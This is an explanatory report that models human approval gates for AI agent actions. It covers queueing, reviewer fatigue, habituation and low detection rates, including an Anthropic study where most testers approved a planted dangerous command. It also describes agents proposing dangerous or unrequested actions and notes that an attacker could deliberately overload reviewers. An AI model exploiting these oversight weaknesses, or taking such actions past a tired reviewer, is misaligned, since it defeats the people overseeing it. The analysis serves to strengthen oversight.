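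$$S(x) = 229x^2 - 267x + 99 \text{ seconds}$$

On this curve a task takes 99 seconds at $x=0$, 21 seconds at $x=0.58$ and 61 seconds at $x=1$. Someone who works without stopping ends up near $x=1$ and completes 59 tasks an hour.

Their remedy is a threshold rule. The software releases the next task only when $x$ is at or below a fixed value. Until then the operator rests, even if tasks are waiting, but no task is refused. With τ at five minutes, the best threshold on this curve is about 0.66. Each task then takes 22 seconds, followed by 11 seconds of rest while $x$ falls back to the threshold. At 33.5 seconds per task, the operator completes 107 tasks an hour while resting a third of the time.

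The proof that no other rule does better rearranges any schedule that handles $n$ tasks and leaves the operator as tired as at the start. Its periods of work and rest can be reordered into $n$ cycles, each with one task and enough rest to return the operator to the level of fatigue at which the cycle began. Each cycle takes at least 33.5 seconds here, so the whole schedule takes at least $33.5n$ seconds. The threshold rule achieves this minimum because it repeats the shortest cycle for as long as tasks are waiting.

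Without the rule, an operator can get stuck working slowly at a load well within their capacity. Suppose a task arrives every 45 seconds, or 80 an hour. An operator who starts each task at $x=0.49$ finishes it in 23 seconds and recovers to 0.49 in the remaining 22, so this can go on indefinitely. But clearing a backlog of about seven tasks without a pause pushes $x$ past 0.86, and above that level the gaps between tasks are too short for recovery. The operator keeps slowing until each task takes 61 seconds, and the backlog then grows by 21 tasks an hour.

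Savla and Frazzoli prove these results for identical tasks that arrive at fixed intervals, and only for curves that rise steeply enough near $x=1$. Whether planned rest helps depends on that steepness. If fatigue builds up slowly compared with the length of a task, $x$ settles close to the share of time worked, and the operator completes $x/S(x)$ tasks per unit of time. Working less than full time raises this rate only if $S$ grows proportionally faster than $x$.

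### What rest is worth to the queue

Suppose a reviewer completes 60 reviews an hour when rested and 40 when tired. Working rested for 50 minutes and then taking a ten-minute break produces 50 reviews, 10 more than working through the hour tired. If the tired reviewer could still complete more than 50 an hour, the break would lower output. A break that takes a sixth of the time therefore increases output only if it raises working speed by more than 20%.

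In *Stabilizing a Queue Subject to Activity-Dependent Server Performance*, Lin, La and Martins (2019) extend the result to random arrivals. They divide time into short steps, and a task arrives in each step with a fixed probability. This approximates a Poisson stream when the steps are short enough. The server has an activity level that can rise by one during work and fall by one during rest. The probability that the current task finishes in the next step depends on this level.

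These probabilities can follow any pattern, so performance may peak at several activity levels. Lin and colleagues prove that no rule based on the current state of the system can sustain a higher arrival rate than the best threshold rule. The number of candidate thresholds differs from the number of activity levels by at most one, so a computer can try them all without knowing the arrival rate.

The model can be reduced to two levels of fatigue for the running example. A fresh reviewer does 60 reviews an hour and tires after 50 minutes of work on average. A tired reviewer does 40 an hour and recovers only by resting, which takes ten minutes on average. That leaves two sensible rules to compare: the reviewer rests only when the list is empty, or finishes the current review and rests as soon as tiredness sets in.

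| Reviewer | Most reviews an hour, list never empty | Blocked at 48 an hour, K = 5 | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never tires | 60 | 8.9% | 1.6 min |
| Rests only when the list is empty | 40 | 19.4% | 2.7 min |
| Rests as soon as tired | 49.8 | 19.2% | 2.6 min |

Planned rest raises the maximum sustainable rate by a quarter, but it makes almost no difference when the queue has only five places. A queue that short empties often enough to give the reviewer some rest anyway, and it fills up during planned breaks, so new actions are turned away. Planned rest is much more useful when the queue has many places. With unlimited places, 48 actions an hour would eventually overwhelm a reviewer who rests only when the queue is empty, while one who rests when tired could just keep up.

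In *Scheduling a Human Channel*, Bastopcu and Ulukus (2018) study when to schedule rest if the number of tasks and shift length are known in advance. They set a cap on $x$ and assume diminishing returns from time spent on a task. The best plan is to work without rest until $x$ reaches the cap, then alternate work and rest so that each task ends exactly at the cap. With a cap of 0.8 and τ at one hour, a rested reviewer would work for 97 minutes before the first break and just under 80% of the time after that. The cap is an input, so the result can't be used to choose it.

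Savla and Frazzoli prove that tasks of varying size allow a higher throughput than identical tasks with the same average size. Doubling a task's length less than doubles the rest needed after it, because $x$ levels off as it nears 1. They suggest repackaging work into tasks whose sizes are as uneven as possible.

That advice looks unsafe for an approval gate. Their model fixes the operator's speed for a whole task when the task starts. In their most extreme example, one task in 200 takes about 70 minutes, and the operator works at a fresh person's speed throughout. Lin and colleagues let speed change during a task, which is more realistic. Even if the gain in throughput were real, very uneven review times would lengthen the wait for actions queued behind the long reviews.

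### The evidence that people slow down

The models draw on the Yerkes–Dodson law, which holds that performance is best at a moderate level of arousal. The law comes from a 1908 experiment in which Robert Yerkes and John Dodson measured how quickly mice learned to avoid an electric shock. Psychologists dispute how far it applies to people at work. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (Jog, La and colleagues, 2019) notes that performance tends to keep rising with arousal on easy tasks but not on difficult ones. A model of one reviewer might therefore need different performance curves for file edits and for changes to a production database.

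Treating the share of time worked as a measure of arousal is another uncertain assumption, for which Savla and Frazzoli (2012) offer what they call "preliminary empirical evidence" in *A Dynamical Queue Approach to Intelligent Task Management for Human Operators*. If the left side of their U-shaped curve is right, it may matter more for approval gates than the right side. Where an automated check screens requests first, a reviewer may get only a few a day, and the danger is that they handle each one slowly because they have had little recent work.

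Field studies of workload are better evidence, and they mostly find that people speed up at first. *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety* (Kc and Terwiesch, 2009) examined 17,000 trips, averaging 13 minutes each, by hospital staff who move patients between departments. When the share of staff who were busy rose by 20%, trips took about 3% less time. But when that share had stayed 10 percentage points above its usual level for the previous four hours, trips took 0.9% longer.

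The tiring effect is far smaller than a fall from 60 reviews an hour to 40. These transporters were busy 76% of the time on average. The study's estimates imply that if a transporter were kept fully busy for four hours, overwork would slow them by about 2% and load would speed them up by about 5%. Extra breaks would not have raised their output.

The effects were larger in the same hospital's heart surgery unit, where Kc and Terwiesch followed 2,740 patients and counted the whole stay as the service time. When occupancy rose 10%, stays were about 20% shorter. Each 0.01 of extra load sustained over a week made stays 2% longer, or about six hours, so most of the initial reduction would disappear if a 10% rise lasted a week. Part of that reduction came from sending patients home early, which frees a bed without anyone working faster.

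Studies in other workplaces have also found both speeding up and slowing down. Delasay and colleagues review research in which toll collectors, waiters and bank staff who process loan applications all sped up under load. The loan staff are probably the most similar to people approving agent actions. Some of the improvement at the toll booths came from drivers, who had their money ready by the time they reached the front. Some call-centre staff took longer over each call the more calls they had handled since their last gap of over an hour. When emergency departments were busy, some tasks went faster and others, such as collecting laboratory specimens, went slower.

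There may also be a point beyond which extra effort no longer helps. *Past the Point of Speeding Up* reports an N-shaped relation between hospital occupancy and length of stay, in which stays lengthen as wards fill, then shorten, then lengthen again. The study attributes the last rise to staff no longer being able to make up for the workload by working harder. It estimates that bringing in flexible staff at busy times could have saved the hospitals in its sample up to $138 million over 23 months.

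A heavy workload probably slows a reviewer of agent actions over many hours, but over a few minutes it could slow the reviewer down or speed them up. The size of the effect is unknown. Delasay, Ingolfsson and colleagues (2019) argue in *Load effect on service times* that measuring how service times change with load is not enough without knowing why they change, because load can change the amount of work in a task, the speed of the work or the delays during it. For example, a reviewer who gets through a long list quickly may be concentrating harder or reading less of each request.

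### A rate that drifts during the shift

Steady-state formulas describe a queue whose rates have stayed constant long enough for it to settle. Suppose the example's reviewer starts the day at 60 reviews an hour and slows evenly to 40 by the end of the eighth hour. A five-place list settles within minutes, so the formula still works if an analyst applies it to each short period in turn. Blocking rises from 8.9% at the start of the day to 25.1% at the end and averages 15.7%. Using the day's average rate of 50 gives a close estimate, 15.0%, but doesn't show that nearly two thirds of the blocking happens in the second half of the day. An analyst who timed the reviewer only at the start of the day would predict little more than half the true average.

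If the queue has unlimited room, the reviewer's average rate is no use for predicting the wait. At an average of 50 reviews and 48 arrivals an hour, the M/M/1 formula gives a mean wait of 29 minutes, but that figure applies only in the steady state. A queue this close to full load approaches its steady state with a time constant of about 49 hours, so it would need weeks of working days at constant rates to reach it. In practice, the reviewer keeps up easily in the morning, then slows to below the arrival rate after four hours and 48 minutes. Over the rest of the day, about 13 more actions arrive than they can review.

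Splitting the day by the clock works only if every day is alike. When speed depends on past work, the afternoon is slower only after a heavy morning. Delasay, Ingolfsson and Kolfal account for this by adding a single count to the state of the queue. The count rises with each job completed while the whole team is busy and falls while someone is idle. They found that a model that used queue length as a stand-in for fatigue was a poor approximation, even with its rates tuned for the best fit.

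They also warn that staffing by a fixed-rate formula can lead a manager to alternate between cutting and adding reviewers. A manager who measures the rate while reviewers are hurrying may conclude that the team is too large and cut it. The remaining reviewers become overworked and slow down, and the same formula then gives a larger team size.

A team could check whether its reviewers slow down by comparing their review times soon after a break with those after a long run of work, for similar actions and at the same list length. If reviews take longer after the long run, the reviewers are probably tiring. Steady times are harder to interpret, because a tired reviewer can keep up the pace by looking less closely.

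## Fatigue that makes the reviewer check less

A reviewer who reads less of each request finishes sooner, so blocking and waiting both fall. Suppose the example's reviewer handles 60 actions an hour with one or two present but speeds up to 90 with three or more. The relative weights of the six states become 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.341, 0.182 and 0.097, which add up to 3.060. The queue then blocks 3.2% of actions instead of 8.9%, and the mean wait falls from 1.56 minutes to 0.95. A better screen that made requests easier to understand could produce the same figures. A log of arrivals and answers wouldn't show which had happened, because it doesn't record the detection rate.

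### One dangerous command per tester

The detection rate of 13.6% comes from an August 2026 Anthropic study. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

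Of the 1,053 testers, 143 rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% among those who saw it early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The reviewer in the running example answers 50 requests in a little over an hour.

The overall figure has a sampling error of only about two percentage points either way. The decline is harder to interpret, because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The rejection rate could fall from 17% to 5% without anyone becoming less vigilant. This would happen if careful testers rejected 20% of dangerous commands throughout a session and hasty ones 5%, four in five of the early commands went to careful testers, and only hasty testers got through 50 prompts. Anthropic does not say how the study chose when to show the dangerous command, or whether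 the testers in long sessions resembled the others.

The testers also had no project of their own to protect, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, which it published to support making its automated check the default. That check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, points out that the check would still have let 11% through.

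The testers added very little to the automated check. They rejected 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that it allowed and 15% of those that it blocked. Using both would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the automated check alone.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

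Approval rates are weaker evidence. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate for permission prompts as a sign that many users click through reflexively. But if one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects every dangerous prompt and no others approves 99.9%, while someone who approves everything without reading approves 100%. Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they still read some of what they review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Software that turns repeated approvals into standing permission could therefore make approvals given out of habit permanent.

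Two smaller experiments, one of them by Hossain and colleagues, found much higher detection rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who reviewed each action rejected 59.6% of those that went beyond the assigned task. Their decisions depended heavily on the action, and they allowed 88% of unrequested calls to the airport but only 21% of public posts about the user's travels.

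| Study | Unsafe or unrequested actions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 per session, among dozens of prompts | 13.6% |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection?* | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |

The command in Anthropic's study should have been the easiest to catch, because it was clearly dangerous, while many of the unsafe actions in the other studies looked harmless. The testers probably missed it because they had stopped looking or did not expect it, more than because they could not recognise it.

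### Fatigue, habituation and rarity

Fatigue builds up with work and fades with rest. Psychologists call the loss of attention it causes in long monitoring tasks the vigilance decrement. According to *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, it usually appears as slower responses and fewer detections. A reviewer who tires in this way lets more dangerous actions through but also slows down, so longer waits in the queue are some warning of the problem.

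Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps repeating. The standard definition, which the review *Habituation to pain* quotes, excludes tiredness of the senses or muscles. Habituation can set in within minutes and makes people faster. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures.

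Reviewers can miss problems because they are rare, even when the reviewers are rested and new to the job. People who search for something that seldom appears often miss it when it does, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that it affects trained radiologists and airport screeners, and that most attempts to reduce it have had little success.

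Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's ability from their caution. Suppose each action gives the reviewer an impression of danger that varies along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve is centred on 0 for harmless actions and on $d'$ for dangerous ones, and the reviewer rejects any action whose impression exceeds a threshold $t$. Then

$$P(\text{reject a harmless action}) = 1-\Phi(t), \qquad \text{detection rate} = 1-\Phi(t-d')$$

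where $\Phi(x)$ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of $x$.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The increase in evidence demanded tended to be larger in smaller studies, so the true increase may be smaller than the average.

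The rate at which a reviewer rejects harmless actions can help show whether the threshold has risen or ability has fallen. Suppose a reviewer starts by rejecting 3% of harmless actions and 17% of dangerous ones, which corresponds to $t = 1.88$ and $d' = 0.93$. If the threshold rises until detection is 5%, the reviewer rejects only 0.5% of harmless actions. If ability falls and the threshold stays the same, detection can also drop to 5%, but the reviewer still rejects 3% of harmless actions. At about 350 reviews a day, the reviewer would reject about two harmless actions a day in the first case and ten in the second, a difference a team could notice within a week or two. The test does not completely separate fatigue from rarity, because some of the research in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* also attributes much of the vigilance decrement to a shift in the threshold.

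Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Reviewers of agent actions seldom get such clear feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the effect. But each approved command that runs without trouble gives the reviewer a little more reason to think approving was correct.

Some of the effect may come from boredom. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in half of the displays for some people and in a tenth for others. After a quarter of the displays, the software asked whether they had been thinking about the task. People missed the T more often when it was rare, and most of the analyses attributed most of this difference to mind wandering. Rarity made people quicker to answer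 that there was no T, but mind wandering made them slower, so a reviewer's speed is an unreliable sign of attention.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked real code reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes written by AI agents. Over seven months, they approved 28% of these changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by people in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient in general.

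Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the best explanation, because effort fell as approvals rose. Earned trust could also explain this, since a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent would check less, and approvals need fewer comments than requests for changes. The study did not measure whether the agents' code improved. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes waiting, so reviewers could have spent less time reading even as the delay grew.

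### When more review lets more danger through

If each review makes the next one less reliable, escalating more actions can reduce safety. Emre Turan simulates this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, with a reviewer whose chance of catching a dangerous action after $\ell$ reviews is

$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\, \ell-\ell_0)\big)$$

Here $\ell_0$ is the number of reviews before fatigue begins. If it is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, half of them at the 50th, and a fifth from the 65th onwards.

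The simulation uses the paper's 125 labelled actions, 83 of which count as dangerous, and varies the risk score at which the software escalates an action. A dangerous action gets through if the software doesn't escalate it or if the tired reviewer approves it.

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the software escalates everything |
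|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating only the riskiest actions can be safer than escalating all of them, because reviewers tire. Suppose 10 of 100 actions are dangerous, and the software ranks 8 of those 10 among the 25 riskiest. If it escalates only those 25, a reviewer who stays fresh for 25 reviews catches all 8, and 2 get through. If it escalates all 100 in random order, the reviewer catches 56% of the dangerous actions on average, and 4.4 get through. The reviewer now sometimes catches the 2 that the software ranked too low, but is tired before many of the other 8 arrive. If the software had ranked only 5 of the dangerous actions in the top 25, escalating everything would be safer.

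The paper presents this as a consequence of its assumptions. Nobody fitted the formula to human reviewers, and it has no term for rest. It also assumes that a fresh reviewer never misses anything, which is far from what Anthropic found. If detection in the simpler case started at 17% and fell to 5% along the same curve, 8.6 of the 10 dangerous actions would get through with selective escalation and 9.0 with full escalation. Selective escalation would still be safer, but the choice would matter far less than improving the review itself.

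The same weakness gives an attacker a reason to overload the reviewer deliberately, as another of the paper's simulations illustrates.

### Why a busy reviewer may choose to skip checks

A reviewer doesn't have to be tired or bored to check less. In the model by Bartolucci and Vivo, a busy queue can make skipping checks the rational choice. After a quick look at a piece of AI work, the reviewer estimates a probability π that it contains an error. Checking it for a time $r$ reduces that probability to $\pi e^{-\kappa r}$, where κ measures how effective the checking is. If an escaped error costs $D$ and each minute of the reviewer's time costs θ because it delays the tasks behind, the expected cost is

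$$D\,\pi\, e^{-\kappa r} + \theta r$$

Another minute of checking is worthwhile only while it reduces the first term by more than it adds to the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best checking time:

$$r^* = \frac{1}{\kappa}\,\ln\frac{\kappa D \pi}{\theta}, \qquad \text{if } \pi > \pi^* = \frac{\theta}{\kappa D}$$

If $\pi$ is below the threshold $\pi^*$, the reviewer does best not to check. If $\pi$ is above it, the reviewer stops when the remaining risk has fallen to $\pi^*$, and so catches a share $1-\pi^*/\pi$ of the errors.

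The threshold $\pi^*$ is proportional to θ, the cost of the reviewer's time, so tripling θ triples the threshold. In the table, it rises from 1% to 3% for a reviewer who removes 63% of the remaining risk with each minute of checking (κ = 1 a minute).

| Estimated risk | Checking time, threshold 1% | Errors caught | Checking time, threshold 3% | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
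| 2% | 42 s | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 97 s | 80% | 31 s | 40% |
| 20% | 180 s | 95% | 114 s | 85% |

The cost θ rises steeply with the load, because a minute of checking delays more tasks when the queue is long. For exponential review times and an unlimited queue, θ is proportional to $\lambda\rho^2/(1-\rho)^2$ under Bartolucci and Vivo's definition. If reviews stayed at one minute, an increase from 30 actions an hour to 48 would multiply θ by about 26. The actual rise is smaller, because the reviewer responds with shorter checks, which shorten the queue and lower θ. The model's solution is the point where these two effects balance.

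Riskier work can make the reviewer less thorough. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, risky drafts become more common while the arrival rate stays the same. More drafts are then worth checking, the checks and repairs lengthen the queue, and the threshold for checking rises from 11% to 33%.

Skipping checks is rational here only if the reviewer judges the potential damage $D$ correctly. For an action that could delete a production database, $D$ is so large that almost any risk justifies a check. But a reviewer whose manager measures speed, and who doesn't have to repair the damage, has a reason to act as if $D$ were small.

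The argument also depends on the reviewer's first look at a command. If a dangerous command looks routine, the reviewer will estimate a low risk and not check it. A clearly dangerous command should get a high estimate, so this model does not easily explain why most of Anthropic's testers approved one. They may have skipped even the first look.

### Combining the queue with the detection rate

The safety of the gate depends on the blocking probability $p_K$, the detection rate $d$ and the rule for actions that find the queue full. As before, the gate stops a share $(1-p_K)\,d$ of dangerous actions if the software lets those actions run. If the software refuses them, the share is

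$$p_K + (1-p_K)\,d$$

The formula for refusals assumes that actions arrive at random and that the agent doesn't cause the same harm another way. The table applies the formulas, with Anthropic's early and late detection rates, to a steady reviewer and to one who speeds up to 90 reviews an hour when three or more actions are present.

| Reviewer | Blocked | Detection rate | Dangerous actions stopped if blocked actions run | Dangerous actions stopped if the software refuses them |
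|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 8.9% | 17% | 15.5% | 24.4% |
| Steady | 8.9% | 5% | 4.6% | 13.4% |
| Speeds up | 3.2% | 17% | 16.5% | 19.6% |
| Speeds up | 3.2% | 5% | 4.8% | 8.0% |

If a reviewer goes from steady to hurried work and detection drops from 17% to 5%, blocking falls by almost two thirds, but the share of dangerous actions stopped falls by more than two thirds under either rule.

A reviewer might instead be careless only when hurrying. Suppose the reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions in reviews that finish at the normal pace and 5% in reviews that finish at the fast pace. About 39% of reviews finish at the fast pace, so the average detection rate is 12.3%. If blocked actions run without review, the gate then stops 11.9% of dangerous actions, compared with 15.5% for the steady reviewer.

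Shorter queues can make up for only a small loss of reviewer attention. If blocked actions run without review, even removing all blocking would only make up for a fall in detection from 17% to 15.5%. If the software refuses blocked actions, removing all blocking would make the gate less safe unless detection rose to 24.4%.

That last result exposes a weakness in the measure. A full queue refuses dangerous and harmless actions alike, so with a steady reviewer and 5% detection, two thirds of the dangerous actions stopped are ones that nobody looked at. By this measure, a gate that refused everything would be perfect. It is better to compare the share of dangerous actions stopped with the share of harmless ones stopped. If the reviewer rejects a share $f$ of harmless actions, the difference is

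$$(1-p_K)(d-f)$$

under both rules, because refusals at a full queue add the same amount to each share. With $f$ at 3%, the steady reviewer's gate stops dangerous actions 12.8 percentage points more often than harmless ones when detection is 17%. When detection is 5%, the difference is only 1.8 points, so the gate is barely better than one that rejects actions at random.

A queue log gives $p_K$, but measuring $d$ requires planting dummy dangerous commands, as Anthropic did. To distinguish 17% detection from 5% reliably, a team would need about 105 dummies early in sessions and another 105 late. If one request in a hundred were a dummy, the example's reviewer would take about 60 working days to see that many. Planting them more often would be quicker, but dangerous commands would then be less rare, and the reviewer would probably catch a larger share of the dummies than of real dangers under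 normal conditions.
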